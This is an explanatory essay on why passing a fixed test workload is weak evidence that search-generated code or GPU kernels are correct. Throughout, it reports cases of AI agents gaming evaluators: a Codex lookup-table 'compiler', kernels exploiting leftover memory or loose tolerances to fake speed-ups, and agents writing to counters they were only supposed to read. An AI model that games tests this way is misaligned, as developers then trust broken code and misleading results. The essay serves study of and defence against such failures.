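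The researchers also gave a coding agent access to the whole simulator and ran it ten times. Four of the ten resulting policies changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another contained a double free, releasing the same memory twice, which could cause a crash or corrupt data. No test triggered that bug and it didn't affect the measured results, so it was an ordinary error rather than overfitting.

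Much stricter limits removed these problems but also most of the benefit. In another experiment, a standard policy picked eight objects and the evolved code only chose which of them to evict. When the standard policy was LRU, which evicts the object that has gone unused for longest, the combination improved on evicting the oldest object by 0.05% to 7.76%. LRU alone improved on it by 0.04% to 7.53%.

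Vulcan, the system that came out of these experiments, lets the model write only the function that makes the decision. There are two kinds. A Value function calculates a number, such as how many servers to run. A Rank function gives each object a score, and code written by the developers selects the objects with the highest scores. An eviction function might look like this (an invented example, in Python for readability):

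```python
def score(obj, now):
    return (now - obj.last_access) * obj.size / obj.count
```

An 8-kilobyte object that the program has used four times, most recently 60 seconds ago, scores 60 × 8 / 4 = 120. A 2-kilobyte object used once, 100 seconds ago, scores 100 × 2 / 1 = 200, so the cache evicts it first. The function may be a poor policy, but it can't make the memory count wrong, because it has no access to the code that does the counting.

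The function also can't store anything between calls. If it needs a moving average or a percentile, it gets one from a library of tested components, which Vulcan calls listeners. The model writes in a small language called Anvil, which has no pointers, recursion, unbounded loops or dynamic memory allocation. Every well-formed Anvil program therefore finishes and can't cause a double free or a memory leak.

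These restrictions guarantee safe execution on every input, as long as the developers' own code and the Anvil compiler are correct. They don't guarantee good decisions, because the quality of the decisions still depends on the workload. Dwivedula and colleagues report up to half as many cache misses as existing policies on specific workloads. For another task, renting cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time, the search found one general rule that beat all the existing ones, so specialisation isn't always necessary.

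An earlier version of the paper tested how well specialised policies work across a stated range. The researchers sorted the 106 recordings into ten groups with similar traffic, evolved a policy for each group using one of its recordings, and tested it on the whole group. Compared with 13 existing policies, the evolved one came first in three groups, second in four and third in three, so an existing policy did better in seven of the ten groups. The search used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and a stronger one might do better.

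Low cost is a good argument for specialisation. In the same version, on a different memory-management task, 150 rounds of search for each of four applications cost about $37 in total. But that figure excludes the cost of testing and maintaining each new policy separately.

A specialised policy is also harder to keep within its range than the counting program. A program can check exactly whether a number lies between 0 and 999, but it can only estimate whether current traffic resembles the group that a policy was evolved for. The earlier version proposes a classifier that monitors the traffic, picks the closest policy and starts a new search if none fits. If the classifier picks badly, the cache answers fewer requests and the system slows down, but users still receive the right data. Specialising a heuristic to perform well on certain traffic is therefore much less risky than specialising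 a program to give correct answers only on certain inputs.

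## Why passing a fixed workload is weak evidence of correctness

Each standard of correctness applies to the whole intended domain, but an evaluator runs a variant only on the workload. A pass does rule out every program that fails there. The argument that it nevertheless leaves a lot of doubt has four premises:

1. A program's behaviour on tested inputs doesn't settle its behaviour on other inputs.
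2. The workload is rarely a random sample of the intended domain.
3. The search uses the same workload to choose among many candidates.
4. Dropping untested behaviour often saves time, so selecting for speed favours programs that drop it.

Hand-written software also has untested inputs and unrepresentative tests. Evolutionary search adds repeated selection on the same inputs and a reward for speed.

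### Untested inputs

A function that takes three yes-or-no values and returns yes or no has eight possible inputs. If the workload tests six of them, a function can return either answer on the other two and still pass, so four different functions pass and only one is correct. Each additional untested input doubles the number that pass. With ten yes-or-no values and 100 tests, 924 inputs remain untested, and about 10²⁷⁸ functions pass.

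A lookup table is an extreme case, because it stores the right answers for the workload and calculates nothing. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, such as writing a C compiler or a database, with one set of visible tests and one set of hidden tests. In one search, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a table. This 2,900-line "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

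However, the programs being tested aren't picked at random from all those that fit the tests. Language models tend to write sensible code, and a sensible program that handles 100 inputs correctly will probably handle the next one too. Some evidence supports this. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. In *Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance Optimizations*, Klepl, Brabec and Kruliš (2026) had GPT-5.1 make 2,080 separate attempts to speed up numerical programs. Of these, 822 failed, mostly because the code crashed or didn't compile, and the researchers recorded wrong numerical results in only 91. But an attempt that was wrong only on untested inputs would have counted as a success.

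Sensible code can also rest on an assumption that the workload never violates. Zhao and colleagues found many more failures of this kind than deliberate exploits. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature of a query, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. One such database passed every visible test, because each test used a single feature. It passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features as the task description required. The parts of the program couldn't exchange the information they needed.

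Language models' tendency to write sensible code therefore makes lookup tables unlikely, but it protects much less against mistaken assumptions. The SpecBench agents wrote whole programs from scratch, though, so their failure rates probably overstate the risk of a small edit to a working program.

### Workloads that are not random samples

If the workload were a random sample of the inputs that a program will meet in use, a pass would put a limit on its failure rate. Let p be the probability that the program gives a wrong output on one such input. It then passes n independent inputs with probability (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the limit:

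(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes n random inputs, 3/n is an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence, because a program with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the n inputs more than 95% of the time. For 100 inputs, the bound is 3%, which could still mean 30,000 wrong answers in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million inputs.

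The calculation assumes that the researchers finalized the program before they drew the inputs, and that they drew them from the inputs the program receives in actual use. Most workloads don't meet the second condition, because people choose inputs that are easy to obtain, quick to run or typical of one application. For the distinct-count workload, the bound would apply only to lists of numbers from 0 to 999.

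Zhao and colleagues found a real example in a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on the more than 900 programs in GCC's "torture suite", and it passed them all. On the SpecBench compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of this gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject. For instance, it accepted a program that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

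A carefully designed workload can be better evidence than a random one, however. Klepl and colleagues argue this for PolyBench, a collection of 30 numerical programs that researchers use to test compilers. The sizes of its tables are not divisible by common tile sizes, so a loop that forgets the leftover rows will give a wrong result. Its data are also not symmetric, so a program that confuses rows with columns will usually give a wrong result, an error that symmetric data can hide. They conclude that incorrect code is unlikely to pass on all the tested sizes by chance, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee the full equivalence that production software would need.

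This is a good reason to trust PolyBench results more than results on arbitrary inputs. The designers anticipated common mistakes in rewriting loops, and the model mostly rewrote loops. But awkward sizes can't expose an error that depends on something the designers never varied. The 3/n bound also has no equivalent for hand-picked inputs, because nobody knows how often their features occur in use.

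The argument also depends on the words "by chance". Klepl and colleagues deliberately gave the model no feedback from earlier attempts and requested only five attempts for each combination of program, framework and prompt. An evolutionary search may test thousands of candidates, and uses earlier results to write later ones.

### One workload for thousands of candidates

A program that is wrong on 5% of random inputs has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 of them. But if a search tests 10,000 such programs independently, about 59 should pass, so the search will almost certainly find at least one incorrect program that passes.

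The bound on the failure rate has to allow for this. Suppose researchers write down M programs before they draw the n random inputs. The probability that at least one program with a failure rate above p passes every input is at most M(1 - p)ⁿ, which is no more than M × e^(-pn). Setting this last expression equal to 5% gives

p = (ln M + ln 20)/n.

With 95% confidence, every program that passes has a failure rate no higher than this.

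| Programs fixed in advance | Bound with 100 inputs | Bound with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 12.2% | 0.12% |

Judging by these figures, repeated selection seems to be a minor problem. Choosing from 10,000 programs instead of testing just one only multiplies the bound by about four, and using 407 inputs instead of 100 would bring it back to 3%. Since the evaluator runs automatically, testing 307 more inputs may take very little extra effort.

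But the formula applies only if someone could have listed all the programs before drawing the inputs. In an evolutionary search, the results on the workload influence which programs the model writes next. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. A program has to answer yes or no, where "yes" is correct for half of all inputs and "no" for the other half. The search has access to 100 random inputs but not to the correct answers, and the evaluator returns the number the program got right.

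The search starts with a program that always answers no, which scores about 50. For each of the 100 inputs in the workload, the search adds an exception that makes the program answer yes on that input, and keeps the exception only if the score rises. The final program has a perfect score, but on new inputs it still always answers no and is wrong half the time. The search tested only 101 programs, and for M = 101 the formula would put the failure rate below 7.6%.

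The formula fails here because the search built its last program from the workload's answers. With different answers, it would have ended with a different set of exceptions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, so M has to be 2¹⁰⁰, which raises the bound to 72%. This is consistent with the true failure rate of 50% but useless as evidence that the program works. So M has to count every program the search could have produced with other results, which may be far more than it tested.

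Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeated adaptive use of even a held-out dataset can easily lead to overfitting to that dataset. The repeated repairs to the evaluator in the work on Gemini probes carried the same risk.

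Dwork and colleagues also show that some guarantees remain possible. One of their approaches comes from differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much any single record can influence a published result. Another uses description length, the amount of information needed to describe a result. Applied to a program search, the second idea gives a simple bound. If the search receives b yes-or-no results in total, then, leaving aside the model's own random choices, it can end in at most 2ᵇ programs. The bound becomes

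p = (b × ln 2 + ln 20)/n.

With 100 yes-or-no results and 10,000 random inputs, the failure rate is at most 0.72%. This bound is still useful, but real evaluators usually return more than yes or no. Running times, separate scores and error messages also reveal information about the workload, and an error message that quotes a failed input reveals that input directly.

A search for speed starts from a program that already produces the right answers, but it can select for programs that drop behaviour the workload doesn't test. If a candidate omits a check on its input and still passes, its descendants can inherit the omission.

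### The reward for dropping behaviour

A candidate can gain a little speed by omitting code that the workload never needs, such as the extra code for leftover numbers that was missing from the C loop. The search cannot distinguish such an omission from a legitimate specialisation, because it records only that the candidate passed and was faster.

Programmers might try to prevent this by measuring *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. They would reason that if the workload runs every line of the base program, there is no untested code to drop. Test suites with higher coverage did lead to better patches in the program repair experiments described below. Low coverage is also a useful warning that some code is untested.

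High coverage is much less informative. A test can run a line with one value and leave its behaviour on other values unknown. Running the flag variant of `count_distinct` on [3, 3] executes every line and takes both paths through its condition, but the variant still crashes on [1000]. Deleting code can also raise coverage. If the workload runs 90 of a base program's 100 lines, coverage is 90%. A variant that deletes the other ten lines has 100% coverage, although it has lost everything those lines did. Coverage therefore has to be measured on the base program as well as on the variant.

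Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial errors, called mutants, each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate.

Test suites written by language models show a similar gap. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of generating tests for 129 Python modules. With GPT-5.4, one method produced suites that ran 91.4% of the lines on average but missed 24.7% of the mutants. The researchers' own search method, which selects for both coverage and mutant detection, reached 99.5% coverage and still missed 8% of the mutants. Each missed mutant is a small change in behaviour that an evaluator using those tests would accept.

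### How selection changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, can combine these effects. It is easiest to use with odds, the number of correct candidates for every incorrect one. All the numbers in this example are assumed.

Suppose 60 of 100 candidates are correct. All 60 pass the workload, and so do 4 of the 40 incorrect ones. The search then picks the fastest candidate that passed. Dropping required behaviour saves time, so suppose each incorrect candidate that passed is five times as likely to be the fastest as each correct one.

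| Stage | Correct | Incorrect | Odds of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 60 | 40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After passing the workload | 60 | 4 | 15 to 1 |
| After being picked as fastest | 60 × 1 = 60 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 to 1 |

Testing raises the probability that a candidate is correct from 60% to about 94%. Selecting for speed then lowers it to 75%, which removes most of the improvement in the odds. The winner is still more likely to be correct than an untested candidate, but someone who assumed it was as reliable as any other passing candidate would expect an error one time in 16, when the actual rate is one in four.

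The factor of five is the least certain of these assumptions. Many good speed-ups, such as a better algorithm, drop no behaviour, and a bug can also make a program slower. If correct and incorrect candidates were equally likely to win, the odds would stay at 15 to 1. The factor is probably larger late in a search, when the search has found the large legitimate improvements and skipping a few checks can decide which candidate is fastest.

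The assumption that only one incorrect candidate in ten passes may be too optimistic for ordinary tests. *Small but Mighty* reports a second experiment in which GPT-5.4 rewrote eight modules from the software around a coding agent, with instructions either to preserve behaviour or to change it. The project's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the 217 rewrites that changed behaviour. At that rate, about 30 of the 40 incorrect candidates in the example would pass. The odds that a candidate is correct would then be 2 to 1 after testing but only 2 to 5 after selection for speed, so the selected candidate would probably be incorrect.

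A stronger suite, which the researchers had evolved to detect mutants, rejected 59.9% of the altered rewrites. It also wrongly rejected 4% of the 253 rewrites that preserved behaviour. These rates don't apply directly to a search for speed, because the model made the changes on instruction, not by accident. They also varied a lot, with the existing tests catching 72% of the altered rewrites in one module and under 3% in another, so anyone using such a calculation needs a rate for their own tests.

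### Evidence from automated program repair

Automated program repair systems edit a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Researchers encountered the same problem with these systems well before language models could write the edits. GenProg, the best-known of the older systems, uses evolutionary search and scores each candidate by the tests it passes.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes what happened when researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. The tests would have been adequate for a human programmer, who would have been very unlikely to submit such a repair.

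In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked how common such repairs were by examining patches from GenProg and two other systems, RSRepair and AE, for defects in real C programs. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, for instance by deleting a line or making a function return early.

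| System | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a patch that really passed the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Many reported repairs failed the researchers' check because some of the original test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. Weak scripts explain only part of the problem, because GenProg had patches that passed the researchers' check for 18 defects but had correctly repaired only two of them.

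GenProg produced 110 patches that passed the tests, including several for some defects, and 104 of them were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Some patches removed features that users wanted or introduced security holes. Kali, which could only remove functionality, did at least as well as the other systems. These systems did not select for speed, so weak tests alone were enough for the deletions to pass. A search for faster programs would also favor deletions that reduce running time.

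Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the faulty patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had repaired incorrectly. This time GenProg found no patches. One likely reason is that its edits could rarely express a correct repair.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting more directly. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs from an introductory university course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and an automatic tool generated most of the other. The researchers ran repair tools using one suite and tested the repaired programs on the other. The tools often broke behaviour that the suite used for repair hadn't tested. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to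 fix them.

That last result is the most relevant to a search for speed, where the base program usually passes every test, so edits can break more than they can repair. However, the student programs had only 13 to 24 lines, with six to ten tests per suite, so the rate of damage may be quite different in larger software. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. Weak tests can therefore mislead people too, but a search can try far more edits than a person can.

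Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) also found overfitting in semantics-based repair, which analyses what a program does and constructs a patch to fit, so the older tools' reliance on trial and error isn't the only cause. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that some overfitting is unavoidable without a full specification, because tests only partly define correct behaviour.

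A search for speed can usually find the correct output for a new input by running its base program, whereas a repair system often has no way to find it because it starts from a program known to be wrong. Modern models also write far better edits than GenProg, so its success rate of 2 out of 18 is a poor estimate for current systems. But the GenProg results still show that tests which serve human programmers well may be too weak for an automatic search.

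### When measured gains don't carry over

More recent experiments have used language models to make code faster. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier study by the SpecBench researchers, compared the score visible to an agent with a more realistic score that the agent never saw. It used three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 steps of search per run. The tasks came from two benchmarks:

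| Benchmark | Task | Visible score | Hidden score | Visible gain without a hidden gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 43 GPU kernels | Speed of the kernel alone | Speed of training a whole model with it | 73.8% |
| ALE-Bench | 10 programming contest problems | Results on some test cases | Results on the full hidden set | 46.8% |

The problem was widespread among the models. In the basic configuration, the rate on KernelBench ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between success on the visible score and success on the hidden score also widened during the search on KernelBench, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate improvements and that later steps increasingly select programs that exploit the visible score. The paper doesn't explain why the figure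 at 100 steps is lower than the overall 73.8%.

The results support the concern about repeated selection, but they aren't error rates. A KernelBench run counted if its kernel was faster on its own but full training either failed or was no faster, so the kernel could still be correct on every input. If the kernel takes up little of the training time, speeding it up yields only a small overall gain (Amdahl's law), which timing noise could easily hide. The ALE-Bench figure comes closer to measuring overfitting to a workload, since the hidden score used additional cases of the same problem. But those programs were scored on solution quality, and a low-scoring solution can still be valid.

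The researchers also had the model review its own search for signs of exploitation. When it did so after each improvement in the visible score, the exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Self-review didn't change the evaluator, so a program that exploited the visible score still ranked highly.

In SpecBench, more search didn't reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests either, and broadening the visible tests had mixed results. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but on the C compiler task, broader tests increased it by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues believe broader tests help when an agent can solve the problem but lacks the right feedback, and may not help when the task is too difficult. The first case seems more likely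 for a search that starts from a correct base program, though SpecBench did not test this.

A later experiment by the same team suggests that the problem need not get worse as agents improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of a second agent, which searched for better programs. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then had three versions of the second agent speed up kernels, and tested the faster kernels by using them to train whole models. The original version's gains did not carry over in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, compared with 39% for a version from the middle of the process and 32% for the final one. The rate was also 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

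With 38 combinations, these percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The final agent therefore leads the human-built one by only three cases, which could easily be chance. The decline from 21 to 12 is less likely to be chance, but it comes from a single sequence of agents, and results for the same kernel in different training programs are probably related. The tasks and the model also differed from those in the earlier study, so the rates can't be compared with its 73.8%.

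Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which rewrites caused the decline. One plausible contributor is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. The way the system selected agents may matter more. Each agent searched with a visible score, but the system kept a rewritten agent only if its programs did better on hidden data, so agents that merely exploited the visible score had no advantage. This fits the argument that repeated selection is likely to cause trouble when a search uses the same workload to improve candidates and to select them. A company that runs an ordinary evolutionary search, with one workload for both purposes, can't expect the same improvement.

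## GPU kernels that pass their tests and are wrong

GPU kernels are a common target for automatic search, and researchers have found wrong ones that passed a fixed workload and scored large speed-ups. Most of this work uses KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues released in 2025. Its 250 tasks are 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole neural networks. Each task is to write a faster version of a program in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The model usually writes it in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The PyTorch program is both the base program and the oracle.

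### How KernelBench checks a kernel

KernelBench tests a kernel by running it and the PyTorch program on five random inputs and comparing their outputs number by number, as Sarkar (2026) explains in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. All five inputs have the same shape (the same number of rows and columns). For many tasks, every number in the inputs lies between 0 and 1.

The evaluator accepts a kernel's result x′ if it is close enough to PyTorch's result x:

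|x′ - x| ≤ a + a|x′|.

The value of *a* is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the less precise 16-bit formats (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026, *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*). If the correct result is 2, a 32-bit kernel may be off by about 0.0003.

In one task, each of the five test inputs has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, so the kernel processes about 8 billion numbers in the whole test. But the numbers all come from the same narrow range, and every row has the same length, so a kernel that fails on negative numbers or shorter rows can still pass.

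Wrong kernels pass for two different reasons. Some contain an ordinary mistake that the five inputs don't reveal. Others score well through evaluator exploitation, where a flaw in the evaluator lets a kernel skip the intended work. The model doesn't have to plan this, since a half-finished kernel can benefit from a measurement error too. The difference matters for a search because an ordinary mistake may not save any time, while skipping the work can make a kernel look hundreds of times faster. (Programs can also tamper with the code that scores or times them, which is a separate security problem.)

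### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented a system that used evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system first translated a PyTorch program into a working kernel and then tried to make the kernel faster. In each round, several language models proposed four new kernels. The prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest, so an incorrect kernel that passed the test could become an example for later ones.

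The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times across all 250. In its report, Sakana claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations, and in its public announcement it claimed 10 to 100 times. Sakana also published about 30,000 kernels, 17,481 of which its evaluator had marked as correct, and suggested that others could use them to train models.

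Outsiders soon tested the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that a user of the social network X measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, attributed the false result to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. Another user, main_horse, helped Sakana discover that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check.

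Sakana published a correction within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes its statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana wrote that this happened "in a number of cases" in the statement, and in "a small percentage of cases" in the revised technical report. It repaired the evaluator and began revising its results. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the gains would probably be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% gain is a 2× speed-up, one-fiftieth of the largest speed-up Sakana first claimed.

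If a few of the 186 kernels were wrong, the median speed-up of 1.52 would hardly change. The largest speed-ups are much more likely to be false, because kernels that skip work tend to be the fastest. Lange and colleagues write that they checked their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the benchmark, but it was an outsider who found the flaw.

### Answers left over in memory

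Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found a related flaw in KernelBench's own evaluator while training a language model to write kernels. The evaluator ran the new kernel immediately after the PyTorch program, and the kernel's output reused the memory that still held PyTorch's output. Any position that the kernel didn't fill still contained the right answer, so an incomplete kernel could pass the correctness test.

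Suppose that the correct output is 2, 4, 6, 8 and a kernel calculates only the first two numbers.

| Step | Memory if PyTorch runs first | Memory if the kernel runs first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the kernel starts | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After it writes 2 and 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 0, 0 |
| Result of the test | Pass | Fail |

Testing with more random inputs would not have exposed this flaw, because PyTorch would have left the right answers in memory each time. Baronio and colleagues fixed it by running the kernel first. Before that, a kernel that did half the work could pass in roughly half the time. A kernel that left part of the output empty because of an ordinary bug would also have passed and appeared faster.

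Their model also scored without writing a useful kernel. It copied the PyTorch program, or wrote a broken kernel along with code that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. The output was correct in both cases, so correctness tests could not reject these programs, and the researchers had to forbid certain code instead.

This happened often with a small model of 7 billion parameters, which could rarely write a correct kernel. Training rewarded the few answers that scored at all, and many of those were copies. Ishibashi and colleagues concluded from their circle-packing runs that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but the experience with Kevin suggests that weak models can do so too if honest attempts almost never earn a reward. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but in some tasks it still left the hardest operations to PyTorch.

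### Sakana's second benchmark

In September 2025, Sakana presented robust-kbench, a benchmark designed to close such loopholes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports a new run of the evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The paper gives examples of kernels that still pass KernelBench's test with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, even though the memory flaw had been repaired.

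Sakana AI's new benchmark, *robust-kbench*, varies the inputs and the starting values of a network's weights. Otherwise, according to its documentation, kernels could exploit a fixed input shape or weights of a particular size. The benchmark can also test the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change during training. The AI CUDA Engineer had optimised only the forward pass, which calculates a network's output. A kernel for the backward pass has to produce several further results, which the evaluator can also compare with PyTorch's.

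Sakana also added language models that review each kernel before it runs on the hardware. The company reports that the models classify incorrect kernels accurately. This saves evaluation time, but how thoroughly the remaining kernels are tested still depends on the test inputs.

### When an array of zeros passes

KernelBench's tolerance is too large for some of its tasks, so it accepts a kernel that returns only zeros. For such a kernel, x′ is 0 and the condition becomes

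|x| ≤ a.

With an absolute tolerance of a = 0.0001, an output of all zeros passes if every correct value is smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. The relative part of the tolerance is zero here because it is proportional to the kernel's own output.

Among the first 60 single-operation tasks, Agarwal and colleagues found two where an output of zeros passes at this tolerance and four where it passes at 0.01, the tolerance for 16-bit numbers.

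| Task | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It replaces each number x with eˣ, then divides by the row's total. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the average share is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the largest eˣ is 2.718 and the average is about 1.718. The largest share is then about 1.58 times the average share, or 0.000004, as in the table. So drawing five million inputs from this range instead of five would not expose a kernel that returns zeros.

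Two kernels in the researchers' results passed the softmax test at a tolerance of 0.01. One divided each row into blocks of 1,024 numbers and calculated a separate softmax for each block, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. But a typical value was still only about 0.001, so the error was well within the tolerance. The kernel would have failed at a tolerance of 0.0001. Its speed-up was 1.741 times, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result.

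The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and was measured as 283 times faster than PyTorch. Each of its rows added up to about 0.0026, as expected if it wrote only 1,024 correct values per row. The researchers became suspicious because softmax spends most of its time reading and writing data, so no kernel could do the whole job that much faster. The first kernel's smaller speed-up did not make them suspicious.

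Both kernels were sampled from a language model, and no search or training had rewarded them for speed. A wrong kernel can therefore pass because of this flaw even without optimization pressure to exploit it. A separate program that looked for forbidden library calls missed both kernels because neither contained any. Checking that each row sums to 1 would have caught them.

Larger inputs can make this problem worse. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes enlarging many of the benchmark's tasks to get more reliable timings. One operation that took 0.013 milliseconds in PyTorch now takes 6.97 milliseconds. But doubling the length of a softmax row halves its average output value, so an absolute tolerance that was adequate for short rows can be far too loose for long ones.

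### Mistakes that appear only at certain lengths

Sarkar assembled 24 kernels to find out whether a better test would catch ordinary mistakes. Fifteen were correct, and nine contained the kind of bugs that language models are known to make. One left out a factor of 0.5, another left out a square root, and a third overwrote a running total instead of adding to it.

Sarkar's test varies the shape of the inputs and includes awkward lengths such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. It calculates the reference output with 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 32-bit or 16-bit numbers the kernels use. Each kernel ran on 30 inputs per number format, for a total of about 1,440 inputs across the 24 kernels. The test caught all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

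One of the bugs shows why it is useful to test awkward row lengths. Softmax kernels often process a row in blocks whose length is a power of two, such as 4 or 256. If the row is shorter than the block, the kernel has to fill the spare places with minus infinity, because e raised to minus infinity is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The buggy kernel fills them with 0 instead, so each spare place adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum.

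For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the correct sum is 3, so each share is 1/3. The buggy kernel includes the spare place in its sum, gets 4, and returns 1/4 for each. With 256 numbers in a block of 256, there are no spare places, so the result is correct. In Sarkar's experiment, this kernel failed on 13 of 30 random inputs and on 6 of 10 with awkward lengths, but on none of 10 with regular lengths.

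Sarkar then added a correct and a buggy version of another operation and repeated the test on five types of graphics processor. On every type, the test caught all 10 buggy kernels and passed all 16 correct ones. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one processor, but they add little evidence about other bugs, because the kernels were nearly the same each time.

Sarkar acknowledges that planted bugs can't show how often kernels from real models are wrong. He also chose both the bugs and the test, so a perfect score is less surprising than it would be on bugs someone else had collected.

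The comparison with existing benchmarks also calls for some caution. Sarkar reports that all nine buggy kernels passed a test with one fixed shape, partly because its tolerances were loose. Some of them would fail at KernelBench's tolerance. The kernel without the factor of 0.5 returns twice the correct value. For an input of 1, it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84, which is too large an error to pass at a tolerance of either 0.0001 or 0.01. But another of his kernels multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01, and any test that uses only positive inputs would miss that.

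### Changing the values instead of the shape

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, took the opposite approach, keeping the shapes fixed and changing the values. They argue that writing a kernel for one exact shape is legitimate specialisation, because kernel programmers do it routinely, but that a kernel that works only for certain values has failed to carry out the operation.

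Their test reruns each kernel on four versions of the original input:

| Change | Errors it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| None | Basic mistakes |
| Multiply by 3 | Results that grow too large, and rounding errors in long sums |
| Multiply by 0.01 | Errors close to zero |
| Multiply by -1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

Seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote five kernels for each KernelBench task. On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one model had a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the new test. Of these tasks, 26 were single operations, seven were chains of operations and two were whole networks. Because one such kernel was enough for a task to count, the 14% is not an error rate for kernels.

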